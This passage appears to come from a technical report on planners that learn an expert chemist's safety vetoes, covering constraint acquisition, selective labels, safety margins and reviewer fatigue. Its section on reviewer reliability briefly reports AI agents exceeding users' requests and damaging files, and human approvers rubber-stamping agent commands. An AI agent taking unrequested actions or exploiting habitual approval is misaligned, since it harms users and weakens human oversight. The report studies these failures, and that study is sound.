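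COBOL uses at most one label per step, so 100 steps can never use more than 100 labels. The linear figure barely improves on that limit. Nor does the smooth figure help, which with three settings doesn't drop below one label per step until a campaign has run for about 10²⁰ steps.

The guarantee is true but concerns the very long run. The practical evidence comes from simulations by Xu and colleagues, which started from ten labels and ran for up to 200 steps. The number of labels levelled off within that time, which is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't follow from it.

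### Questions in constraint programming

Researchers in constraint programming have studied the same problem for more than twenty years. Their software finds rosters, timetables and other arrangements that satisfy a list of constraints, and writing that list is often the hardest part. In constraint acquisition, researchers try to learn the list from someone who can recognise a valid arrangement but can't state the rules.

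*Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) describes QuAcq, which starts from a list of candidate constraints. It repeatedly shows the user an example that satisfies every constraint learned so far but breaks at least one remaining candidate. If the user accepts the example, QuAcq deletes all the candidates it breaks. If the user rejects it, QuAcq looks for the reason by asking partial questions, which specify only some of the settings.

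Suppose the chemist rejects a vial at 140 °C, 75% full, for 6 hours. The planner could ask whether anything is wrong with 140 °C and 75% full, leaving the duration open, and she would say yes. If it then asked about 140 °C alone and 75% full alone, she would object to neither, because she allows hot vials if they are half empty and full ones if they are cool. The rule must therefore involve both temperature and fill level.

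QuAcq does this by repeated splitting. It needs at most about 2s log₂ n questions to find the s settings involved in a rule among n recorded ones. For a rule about two settings in a laboratory that records 100 details, that is about 27 questions. A later method, MultiAcq, needs a number of questions proportional to n, according to *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021). If the chemist marks the two settings on the veto form, the planner can skip this stage, which could save more than two dozen questions. If she states the rule, the planner can also skip the next stage.

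For m constraints and b candidates, the total number of questions is of the order of m log n + b. Without partial questions, it can grow exponentially with the number of settings. The b term covers the worst case, in which each acceptance deletes only one candidate. In the vial example, a rule limiting how full a vial can be above a given temperature has 10,000 versions in whole degrees and percentage points, but each answer deletes about half of the remaining candidates, so 14 answers are enough.

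Unrelated rules can take many questions to learn. Twenty reagents form 190 pairs. If any combination of these pairs might be dangerous to mix, there are 2¹⁹⁰ possible sets of rules, and no method can guarantee finding the right one with fewer than 190 yes-or-no answers. Bessiere and colleagues use the same kind of counting to show that, for some simple types of constraint, the number of questions needed grows with the square of the number of variables. If only three pairs are dangerous, QuAcq's splitting finds them in roughly 52 questions, plus a few to confirm that there are no others. But the chemist would have to judge whole groups of reagents at a time, which makes mistakes more likely.

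Starting from accepted examples reduces the number of questions. Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement*, give their software five valid solutions. It lists the patterns that all five share, then asks questions to find out which are real rules and which are coincidences. On five test problems it needed between 172 questions, for an exam timetable, and 808, for Sudoku. An earlier method that relied on questions alone had needed 6,672 for Sudoku. (The paper gives two different totals for three of the problems, such as 275 and 423 for a nurses' roster.)

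Without the questions about coincidences, the learned rules rejected between 18 and 67% of valid solutions in the main comparison, although they never allowed an invalid one. Providing 50 valid solutions instead of five cut the number of questions for the nurses' roster from 423 to 75. A laboratory's logbook could supply such examples without further questions, since it records past runs that the chemist approved. Coincidences in the logbook would also need checking, because if all the logged runs used the same oven, the software might conclude that no other oven is allowed.

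Explanations also reduce the number of questions here. Balafas and colleagues describe an earlier system, LLMACQ, which uses a language model to identify the broken constraint from the user's own words and needs orders of magnitude fewer questions than QuAcq. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) combines yes-or-no questions with requests for plain-language hints to learn rules about the order of events. Its method never asks users whether a finished rule is exactly what they meant, on the grounds that non-experts can't judge that.

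*Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the person with a neural network trained on labelled examples. Its method, FastCA, asks the network up to one question per candidate constraint, and the lists in its tests had between 1,140 and 57,120 candidates. Two of the network's three versions learned from 2,200 and 10,000 examples per problem, and the third assumes that somebody already knows part of the rules. A laboratory with a few dozen vetoes can't train such a network, and it would be dangerous to let a network approve experiments by guessing at the chemist's limits.

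Nearly all of this work assumes correct answers. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) states that no question-based method at the time could handle wrong answers. Belmecheri and colleagues warn that a single wrong answer can make QuAcq and similar methods fail. In FastCA, a wrong answer loses or adds only the constraint in question, but losing a constraint means allowing something that should be forbidden. Methods for noisy data now exist, though *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) says that nobody has yet clearly defined a realistic use for them. Learning from experts' vetoes of experiments would be a good candidate.

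### Label counts by rule and method

A few dozen reviews are enough for the halving searches in the table below, but too few for almost anything that relies on random labels. The counts exclude the additional labels needed to check a finished rule. "Confidence" means the chance of reaching the stated precision.

| Rule to learn | Method | Main assumptions | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature limit, to 1 °C | Halving | No mistakes | 7 |
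| The same | Halving, 13 answers per question | Each answer independently wrong 20% of the time; 95% confidence | 91 |
| The same | Random vials | No mistakes; 95% confidence | about 375 |
| One temperature limit, 5% of vials misjudged | Random vials | No mistakes; 95% confidence | about 60 |
| Vial rule, to 1 °C and 1 percentage point | Halving | Form of the rule known; no mistakes | 14 |
| Vial rule, 5% of all vials misjudged | Random vials | Form known; no mistakes; 95% confidence | about 148 |
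| Vial rule, 5% of forbidden vials misjudged | Random vials | Form known; no mistakes; 95% confidence | about 1,230 |
| Box over three settings, 5% misjudged | Halving | One accepted experiment known; no mistakes | at most 42 |
| The same | Random experiments | No mistakes; 95% confidence | about 575 |
| Any set of dangerous pairs among 20 reagents | Any yes-or-no questions | No mistakes | at least 190 in the worst case |
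| Rosters, timetables and Sudoku | Questions after five accepted examples (Balafas and colleagues) | Every rule is among the candidates | 172 to 808 |
| Best allowed option in a driving simulation | ACOL (Lindner and colleagues) | One linear constraint; known reward; noisy answers | about 100,000 with guarantees, 1,000 with tuned bounds |
| Opinion about yield, 100 steps | COBOL's upper limit (Xu and colleagues) | Constants ignored | 98 if linear; no useful limit if smooth over three settings |

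## Errors that arise when the planner learns only from its own proposals

The chemist judges only what the planner proposes, and the planner proposes what it expects to give a high yield, so her labels in a campaign are not a random sample. The planner has no labels from regions where it never makes a proposal, so its learned rule goes untested there. Asking her more questions can fill that gap. A second problem is that nobody heats a vial she vetoes, so nobody finds out whether it would have burst. More questions can't establish whether the veto was right, because her answers only show what she would allow.

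### Labels only where the planner looked

Suppose the planner has proposed 50 vials, all between 65 and 80% full because fairly full vials give the best yields. The chemist accepted every one up to 110 °C and vetoed every hotter one. The rule "nothing above 110 °C" fits all 50 labels, but it wrongly forbids hotter vials that are at most 60% full, which make up 20% of the planner's range. If the team held back ten of the labels to test the rule, it would still predict all ten correctly, because those vials were also 65 to 80% full.

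The rule may also be too lenient in places. If she also follows the cap rule from the earlier example and rejects anything over 85% full, none of the 50 labels reflects it.

In medicine this fault is called verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test for only some patients, so a diagnostic method's accuracy can appear higher or lower among tested patients than it is among all patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute heart disease, credits Begg and Greenes with describing the problem in 1983. It also cites recent work in which testing a clinical model only on patients with known outcomes gave a substantially biased estimate of its performance.

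These errors do little harm while the planner keeps proposing similar vials. They matter once the search moves to different vials, for example because a new catalyst works best in half-empty vials at 130 °C. The planner then avoids the vials it should try, and the mistake lasts, as it would with an overconfident prior.

### Vetoes that nobody can check

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) studies cases where a person's decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have returned for trial. Similarly, if the chemist accepts a vial that bursts, the mistake is obvious, but if she vetoes one that would have survived, nobody finds out. Experience can therefore make her rule stricter but can rarely make it more lenient.

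Suppose the expert has reviewed 100 proposals, accepted 70 that all ran safely, and vetoed 30. Based on her record, the share of the 100 that would have burst could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data put limits on a quantity but don't determine its value.

Getting a single figure requires assumptions, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two. Among cases with the same recorded details, those with a known outcome must not differ systematically from the rest, and every kind of case must have some chance of being selected. Vetoes can violate both. The chemist may notice a scratch in the glass that the form doesn't record, so the vials she accepts are sounder than those she refuses at the same settings. She also never accepts a full vial at 140 °C, so such cases have no chance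 of being selected.

Disagreement between reviewers helps a little. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a second chemist reviews 100 similar proposals, assigned at random, and vetoes only 15, and the other 85 run safely. If he accepts everything the first chemist would, about half of the vials she vetoes are of a kind he has run without an accident, and the upper limit falls from 30% to about 15%. But this extra information exists only because he took risks that she wouldn't have. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows when such differences between people are enough for an exact answer and when they only narrow the limits.

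### Software that sees only what it accepts

A planner that used its learned rule to approve vials on its own would have the same problem as the chemist. Researchers call this one-sided feedback, or apple tasting. According to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the second name comes from a toy problem in which a learner at a packing plant judges apples by appearance and finds out whether one is bad only by tasting it.

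Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that software which simply refits its model to the cases it has accepted may never correct a wrong rejection. Their argument applies, for example, to a solvent with a true average yield of 52%, when any solvent averaging at least 50% is worth using. Single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, and results with other solvents reveal nothing about this one. The average of the first four runs then has a standard deviation of 2 points and a 16% chance of falling below 50%. If it does, the software drops the solvent, gets no further results and keeps the wrong average for good. If a solvent with a true average of 48% passes by luck, the software corrects the mistake, because it keeps using the solvent and the new results bring its average down.

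Their remedy is to accept a case whenever its estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty is above the cut-off. They prove that the number of rounds needed to bring the average loss down to ε then grows roughly as 1/ε². Their guarantee for software that collects labels only at the start is weaker, at 1/ε³. But the bonus makes the software run doubtful cases by design, which is reasonable when the risk is a disappointing yield from a solvent but not when a vial may burst.

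Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the software choose the order in which it judges a list of n cases, which is closer to what a planner does. They show that, depending on the family of possible rules, the worst-case number of mistakes stays constant, grows no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n. The number grows roughly as √n when the good conditions form a single narrow window in an unknown place.

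For the vial rule, the software makes at most two mistakes, whether the list has 20 vials or 20,000. It can go through the vials from coolest to hottest, accepting each one until a vial bursts. All the remaining vials are at least that hot, so only the fill level still matters, and the software can continue from emptiest to fullest until another vial bursts. All the vials left after that are forbidden. This is an excellent result in theory, but in the laboratory each mistake is an explosion, and the chemist could have given the same two answers without one.

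### Why the best experiment is often on the edge

In the example with the vial 75% full, the planner's score was still rising at 110 °C, so the best vial the chemist would allow was the hottest one. Whenever the result is still improving at a limit, the best allowed option lies at that limit. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, give the example of an aircraft wing, which gets better as it gets lighter until it breaks, so the best wing is only just strong enough to hold.

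BE-CBO is a planner for experiments that return no measurement when they fail. It deliberately searches near the edge of the feasible region. Each round has four steps.

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results of the successful experiments.
2. Train five small neural networks to predict whether an experiment will succeed. Together they give a probability of success, C(x), and an uncertainty, σ(x).
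3. Find the experiment with the highest expected improvement among those where C(x) ≥ 0.5 − σ(x).
4. Run it and add the result or the failure to the data.

The condition in step 3 lets the planner propose designs that it predicts are slightly more likely to fail than succeed, and riskier ones when its prediction is more uncertain. A design with a 34% chance of success might pass early on, when σ(x) is 0.32 and so the cut-off is 0.18. Later, when σ(x) has fallen to 0.04 and the cut-off has risen to 0.46, the same design no longer meets the condition.

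Tian and colleagues compared BE-CBO with other methods on three mathematical functions and nine engineering design problems with 2 to 30 settings. They ran each test 10 times, and every method started from the same 10 random designs and had 200 evaluations in total. BE-CBO was consistently among the best. Another method, built for problems with many settings, did slightly better on the largest problem, a cantilever beam with 30 settings.

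When the same planner instead multiplied expected improvement by the probability of success, it did clearly worse. One reason is that the planner can get stuck when it predicts a huge improvement deep inside the forbidden region. Another failure there hardly changes the already low probability, so the planner proposes nearly the same design again. A fixed probability cut-off of 0.5 did about as well as BE-CBO on small problems, but much worse when there were many settings and few allowed designs.

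To check their premise, the researchers looked at where the best design lies in each of the nine engineering problems. Where the optimum was unknown, they approximated it with millions of evaluations by another optimiser. All nine best designs were on the edge of the allowed region. Five touched one limit, three touched two limits, and the rolling bearing design touched three.

All nine are mechanical design problems, where the goal is typically the least weight or cost that still meets the limits on stress, which tends to put the best design on the edge of the allowed region. Chemical yields often peak in the middle of the range because a product starts to decompose. Tian and colleagues say that the best design may lie inside the allowed region when users impose the limits, and some vetoes are limits of this kind. When they moved the optimum inside the region on the three mathematical functions,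 BE-CBO still found it. The study does support planning for the case where the best experiment is on the edge, because a small error in the learned rule does harm there.

BE-CBO also doesn't account for the consequences of a failed experiment (the paper's examples are broken material and burnt-out motors), so a laboratory shouldn't let it choose which vials to run. But its rule would be a good way to choose which vials to ask the chemist about, since a failure would then lead only to a veto.

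### How large a margin has to be

Suppose the planner's estimate of the temperature limit has a normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 °C. If the planner runs a vial at the estimated limit, it breaks the true limit half the time. With a margin of m °C, the chance of breaking the true limit is Φ(−m/5), which is 16% for a margin of 5 °C, 5% for 8.2 °C and 0.1% for 15.5 °C.

All runs at that temperature share a single 5% risk, because the error in the estimate is the same every time. If the planner runs 20 vials, either all of them are within the limit or none is.

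How much margin is worth having depends on what it costs. If each degree gives up half a point of yield and a forbidden run does as much harm as losing F points, the average cost is

0.5m + F × Φ(−m/5)

This is lowest at a margin of about 12 °C when F = 100 and about 16 °C when F = 1,000, so ten times the harm adds only about 4 °C to the best margin. Halving the standard deviation to 2.5 °C has a larger effect, lowering the best margin at F = 100 from about 12 °C to less than 7 °C. A few more questions near the limit may therefore improve yield enough to be worth asking.

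These margins, especially the large ones, depend on the errors being normally distributed. If the errors have the same standard deviation but fatter tails (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), the margin for 5% hardly changes, at 7.5 °C, but the margin for 0.1% rises from 15.5 to 25 °C. A few dozen labels are too few to distinguish the two distributions, so a claim of 99.9% safety based on such a margin deserves little trust.

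The 5 °C covers only the planner's uncertainty about the chemist's rule, not any error in the rule itself. If her belief about the temperature at which a vial bursts has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the combined standard deviation is 7.1 °C and the margin for a 5% risk rises to 11.6 °C. Her vetoes prevent the runs that would expose such an error, so the team has to estimate its size from evidence outside the campaign, such as a pressure test.

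### Choosing the most permissive estimate

Now suppose the planner can choose among ten solvents, all with a true limit of 110 °C. It has an independent estimate of each limit, with the same 5 °C standard deviation. If yield rises with temperature, the planner will tend to choose the solvent with the highest estimated limit. Although each estimate is unbiased, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 °C, too high.

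| Estimates to choose from | Average error of the highest | Chance of breaking the true limit with an 8.2 °C margin | Margin needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 °C | 5% | 8.2 °C |
| 3 | 4.2 °C | 14% | 10.6 °C |
| 10 | 7.7 °C | 40% | 12.8 °C |
| 30 | 10.2 °C | 79% | 14.6 °C |

A margin that looked safe for one solvent fails 40% of the time when the planner picks from ten. The same problem can arise with fewer solvents, because a learned boundary that spans many fill levels is too lenient at some of them, and a planner searching for the highest yield will find those levels. This effect is smaller than the table suggests because the estimates for neighbouring fill levels are correlated.

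*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general problem. If somebody ranks options by uncertain estimates and picks the top one, the result will on average be worse than its estimate. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, which is where the 4.2 °C in the table comes from. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the top-ranked option is then more often the best one, but it shrinks less than the paper first reported. In 2007 Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulation, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart.

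A wider margin is one remedy. Smith and Winkler recommend another, which is to adjust each estimate with Bayes' rule before choosing. This pulls it towards what one would expect of a typical option. If the limits of different solvents vary around 110 °C with standard deviation t, and each estimate has an error of 5 °C, the adjusted limit is

110 + (estimate − 110) × t² / (t² + 25)

With t = 5, an estimate of 120 °C becomes 115 °C. The remaining uncertainty is 3.5 °C, so a 5% risk requires a margin of 5.8 °C. The planner would therefore run the vial at about 109 °C, whereas with the unadjusted estimate and its 8.2 °C margin it would have run it at almost 112 °C. If the assumed average and spread are right, choosing the highest adjusted limit adds no further error. The weak point is t, which a laboratory must guess if it has never compared solvents. If the guess is too large, most of the curse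 remains.

### Asking about vials that the planner would not propose

The easiest way to fill the gap in the labels is to show the chemist some random vials that nobody intends to run. The rule "nothing above 110 °C" is wrong for 20% of the range, so 14 random vials have a 96% chance of including at least one that contradicts it. Reviewing them takes about a quarter of an hour. Smaller errors take more vials to find. The missing cap rule concerns vials more than 85% full. Those that the learned rule allows make up only about 4% of the range, so finding the missing rule with 95% confidence would take about 70 random vials.

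Asking about vials on both sides of the learned temperature limit is more efficient. The planner could ask about vials at 105 and 115 °C, filled to 30, 50, 70 and 90% at each temperature. The chemist would accept the 30% and 50% vials at 115 °C, which the learned rule forbids, and refuse the 90% vial at 105 °C, which it allows. These eight questions would expose both errors, while ordinary proposals would have covered only the cooler side.

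Questions near the known boundary between allowed and forbidden experiments can't reveal a separate forbidden region far from it. For example, if a reagent solidifies below 35 °C and blocks the needle, only a randomly chosen vial is likely to reveal the problem. It makes sense to ask most of the extra questions near the boundary and choose a few at random.

### Weighting the labels

Another remedy uses the labels that the planner already has. If it knows how likely each kind of vial was to be proposed, it can give more weight to the rare kinds. Suppose it has shown the chemist 50 vials above 110 °C, of which 45 were more than 60% full and 5 were emptier. She accepted only the 5, or 10%. Over the whole range above 110 °C, fuller vials make up 37.5% and emptier ones 62.5%. To match these shares, each of the 5 labels has to count 15 times as much as each of the 45, and the estimated acceptance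 rate becomes

(5 × 15) / (5 × 15 + 45) = 62.5%

which is correct.

This reduces precision because a few labels now have most of the weight. A common measure of the remaining precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 120² / 1,170, or about 12, so the 50 labels give about as much precision as 12 randomly sampled ones.

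If the planner had shown her no emptier vials, the method would fail completely. The weight is one divided by the chance of selection, so it would be undefined because that chance would be zero, and there would be no labels to apply it to. The estimate would stay at 0% however many full vials she judged. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection often fail for this reason, even when the software has all the information the expert has. Cases that experts find easy to refuse never get an outcome. They conclude that under selective labels it is "rarely reasonable" to assume that every case has a non-zero chance of selection.

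Weighting requires every setting to have some chance of selection, but an ordinary planner always picks the setting with the highest score. Weighting becomes possible only if the planner sometimes chooses at random and records the probabilities it used. For example, if one proposal in ten is a random vial used only for labelling, every part of the range has some chance of selection. Most of the correction then comes from the random vials, and the weights just let the planner combine their labels with its others.

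Even with perfect weights, the planner would only learn more accurately what the chemist allows. Weighting the vials that ran cannot show what would have happened to full vials at 140 °C, because nobody has run any.

### Running some vetoed experiments

The direct way to check a veto is to run the experiment anyway. This is acceptable only if the worst outcome is trivial, such as a wasted afternoon and some cheap solvent, and the chemist agrees that it is trivial. Vetoes based on an expected poor yield often qualify. COBOL already runs some such experiments, since it overrides the expert's advice when its checks fail.

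An older approach is to accept, at random, some cases that the software would otherwise reject. Jiang and colleagues describe the original proposal for apple tasting, in which the probability of doing this falls over time. They also cite a study of spam filtering in which random acceptance worked less well than never overriding a rejection. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) criticises methods that do all their exploring at the start, because they make many mistakes in the early rounds. It limits the mistakes in every round instead. A laboratory could similarly allow at most one vetoed run in each batch.

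Random checks of this kind require many experiments for what they reveal. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the chemist's yield vetoes are wrong, the laboratory would have to run 29 of the vetoed experiments and find that she was right about every one. That would use a large part of a campaign, mostly on experiments that a competent person expected to fail. It is better to run the few vetoed experiments where the surrogate model's prediction differs most from her judgment, since a mistake there would lose the most yield. Those results can't be used to estimate how often she is wrong, because the planner didn't choose the cases at random.

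When the chemist vetoes an experiment because of a hazard, the laboratory should measure the cause of the hazard instead of running the vial. Here she fears pressure, so the laboratory can put the same mixture in a steel vessel built for much higher pressures, fill it to 75% and record the pressure as the temperature rises. The test takes a day and provides information that her vetoes had kept the laboratory from getting. If the pressure at 120 °C is far below what the glass can withstand, she may raise her limit.

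## Keeping expert approval reliable over a long campaign

A pressure test can show whether the chemist's limit is right, but the planner also depends on her applying it the same way in the tenth week as in the first. Otherwise her labels will contradict each other and she will approve some hazardous vials. Most of the evidence on how reliably people review over time comes from drug discovery, medical imaging and, more recently, AI agents that ask permission before they act.

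### How consistently chemists reject compounds

In 2002, medicinal chemists at the drug company Pharmacia reviewed about 22,000 compounds that the company might acquire, and rejected any they found undesirable for any reason. *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds* (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004) describes an experiment within this review. The chemists received the compounds in 11 lists of about 2,000, and every list also contained the same 250 compounds that a very experienced senior chemist had already rejected. The 13 reviewers didn't know this. Most of them reviewed two lists, so they saw the 250 twice.

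The chemists were inconsistent, according to figures in a Chemistry World column on the study by Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist. Any two chemists rejected the same compound about 23% of the time, or 28% for the hidden 250. When a chemist saw the 250 for the second time, the rejection rate was only 50%.

These percentages are hard to interpret. Two chemists who each struck out 23% of a list at random would also match on about 23% of each other's rejections, and Lowe doesn't say how many compounds each chemist rejected. He also doesn't say whether the 50% refers to all 250 compounds or only to those the same chemist had rejected the first time. Either way, the figure for the hidden compounds is poor. Lowe suggests that the drudgery of reviewing 2,000 compounds may have played a part, though he adds that such a list isn't long by industrial standards.

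In later work at Novartis, Kutchukian and colleagues found little consensus among chemists, but Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) got much steadier answers from individuals in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*. They showed chemists two molecules at a time and asked which one they preferred. When a pair came up again, each chemist repeated the earlier choice 79 to 100% of the time. The chemists' agreement with their own earlier answers averaged about 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between different chemists was lower, at 0.40 in one round and 0.32 in the next, on a similar scale.

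Choung and colleagues had people compare molecules in pairs because they suspected that ratings of single molecules shift with whatever reference point the rater has in mind. Rejecting a proposal judged on its own has the same weakness. The planner could keep the reference point fixed by showing the chemist each proposal next to a vial she has already judged to be just within her limit, and asking whether the new one is more dangerous.

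These chemists were judging which molecules looked promising, not which were hazardous. A limit of 110 °C is much easier to apply consistently, so a chemist who vetoes vials should be more consistent than they were, at least when the proposal isn't close to her limit.

### Why reviewers get worse

Attention declines during long, repetitive work, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The drop means more false alarms, but specificity does not measure missed cancers. A tired chemist may likewise start to veto safe vials, so her judgement could decline without her seeming careless.

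Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model the decline as a curve that rises briefly while the person warms up and then falls. In one of their example curves, for a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks near 95% after two or three cases, and falls to 91% at the 25th case, 73% at the 50th and 51% at the last. They based the shape on psychological research but simulated the experts, so the numbers are only illustrative. The curve resets between sessions to represent a night's sleep.

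A chemist who reviews five proposals a day will hardly tire in this sense. The bigger danger is that she will approve proposals out of habit, because nearly every one she sees is fine. The best recent data on this come from Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software and can ask its user to approve each command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

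A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

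Anthropic published these figures to argue for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, whereas a chemist could be standing next to the vial. But the 17% matters more than the decline, because more than four in five testers missed the danger before they had seen many requests, so rest breaks alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

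People tend to overlook things they rarely see, and each tester got only one dangerous command in a whole session, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of habit. Problem cases were more common in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that handled tasks such as email and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed every action still approved about 40% of those 7. Some may have been happy with the extra help, so this is weaker evidence of inattention than the dangerous-command results.

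Reviewers can also come to rely on the software and stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble that AI agents had caused with people's files and lists the user's review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let every action through without a prompt, and in 31, with some overlap, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, doctors often dismiss drug-safety warnings in hospital software out of habit because so many of them don't matter. In a laboratory, a chemist might tell the planner to run without her until Monday because everything it proposed last week was fine.

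Approval should be more reliable for vial proposals than for shell commands, because the proposals are short and use the chemist's own terms, and only a few arrive each day. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste, but they were evidently reading them.

If the planner shows the chemist its estimate that a vial is 96% likely to be acceptable, she may go along with it, and the planner would then be learning from its own estimate. The planner should hide the estimate until she has answered.

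### Few hazards among many proposals

Suppose the planner makes 1,000 proposals, which is more than one campaign usually needs but plausible for a busy laboratory over a year or two. Twenty are hazardous. The chemist catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the other 980. If her detection rate falls to 60%, the number of hazardous proposals she misses rises from 2 to 8, while her total rejections fall only from 116 to 110.

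| | Catches 90% | Catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous vials vetoed | 18 | 12 |
| Hazardous vials missed | 2 | 8 |
| Safe vials vetoed | 98 | 98 |
| All vetoes | 116 | 110 |
| Share of vetoes that are right | 16% | 11% |

Even at her best, about five in six of her vetoes are wrong, because safe vials far outnumber hazardous ones. For half of her vetoes to be right, she would have to reject fewer than 2% of the safe vials. Counting her vetoes would hardly reveal her decline, because their number falls only from 116 to 110 while the number of missed hazards quadruples.

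How much the false vetoes harm the planner depends on where they fall. If all 20 hazardous proposals were hot, full vials, the chemist vetoed 18 of those 20 but only about 2 of every 20 elsewhere, a difference that a classifier comparing veto rates between regions could easily detect. If the 20 hazards were all of different kinds, each would produce at most one veto, and the planner couldn't distinguish that veto from the 98 false ones. False vetoes clustered just below the chemist's limit would also mislead the planner by making the limit look stricter than it is.

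Mistaken labels do the most harm to methods that eliminate every rule inconsistent with a label. For example, within the family "nothing more than b% full above a °C", one mistaken veto of a vial at 60 °C and 50% full implies that everything hotter and fuller is forbidden. That is 36% of the planner's range, three times the size of the block that is actually forbidden.

### Fatigue or a changed standard

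A chemist who starts accepting vials she used to refuse may be tired, or she may have learned something. For example, the pressure test in the steel vessel could have shown that full vials are safe up to 115 °C. The planner should ignore the change if it comes from fatigue and adopt it if it comes from new evidence.

Signal detection theory separates how well a person distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily she says "reject". If H is the share of hazardous vials that she vetoes, F is the share of safe vials that she vetoes and z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, her ability to distinguish them is

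d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A change of standard alone moves H and F in the same direction and leaves d′ as it was.

| | H | F | d′ | Vetoes in 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 116 |
| Less attentive | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 110 |
| Equally attentive but more lenient | 60% | 1% | 2.56 | 22 |

Both changes lower detection to 60%, but a chemist who has only become more lenient also stops rejecting safe vials, and her vetoes fall from 116 to about 22. A sharp drop in vetoes is therefore a reason to ask her what has changed.

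If she says she relaxed her limit because of the pressure test, the planner should stop treating the vials between 110 and 115 °C as hazards. If she says she relaxed it because nothing has burst so far, the planner should keep the old limit, since her own vetoes kept anyone from running the dangerous vials.

Anthropic's measurements, reported in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), suggest that experienced users of AI agents approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, so fewer checks don't always mean less attention. Still, a long run of approvals is poor evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep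 moving, and that software shouldn't treat it as consent to the same decision in future.

When the chemist confirms that she has changed her limit, the planner should record the date and show her again a few vials she vetoed just above the old limit. If the change is real, she will now accept a vial at 113 °C and 75% full but still refuse one at 125 °C. If she reverses her earlier answers in both directions, including at temperatures far from her limit, that suggests she isn't paying attention.

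### Test cases and repeated proposals

A missed hazard usually goes unnoticed unless the vial bursts, so the laboratory can't measure the chemist's detection rate from ordinary proposals. Instead, it can mix in vials it already knows to be dangerous, as Pharmacia did for molecules with its hidden compounds. The planner must never run a test vial, even if the chemist approves it. She should know that tests occur, but not when.

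Suppose she normally catches 90% of such vials, and the team wants to know if the rate has fallen to 60%. With 10 test vials, the team could investigate whenever she catches 7 or fewer. That rule would detect the decline 83% of the time and raise a false alarm 7% of the time. If the team instead uses 20 test vials and investigates at 15 or fewer, the figures improve to 95% and 4%. Twenty reviews take about 20 minutes, which is reasonable in a campaign of 1,000 proposals but a large share of the reviewing time in a campaign of a few dozen.

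The tests must be about as difficult as the real hazards. Among people who had labelled pictures of everyday objects, Mou and colleagues found nine who passed the dataset's attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session. A vial 90% full at 150 °C would be too easy a test, because even a distracted chemist would refuse it. A vial 65% full at 116 °C is a better one.

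Mou and colleagues also trained software to use a person's recent record when deciding whether to rely on that person or on its own prediction. With simulated experts whose accuracy drifted, this worked better than methods that assume constant accuracy. A planner shouldn't replace a tired chemist's judgement of a hazard with its own. It could hold the proposal until the next morning or send it to a colleague, but it would need the test vials to do so.

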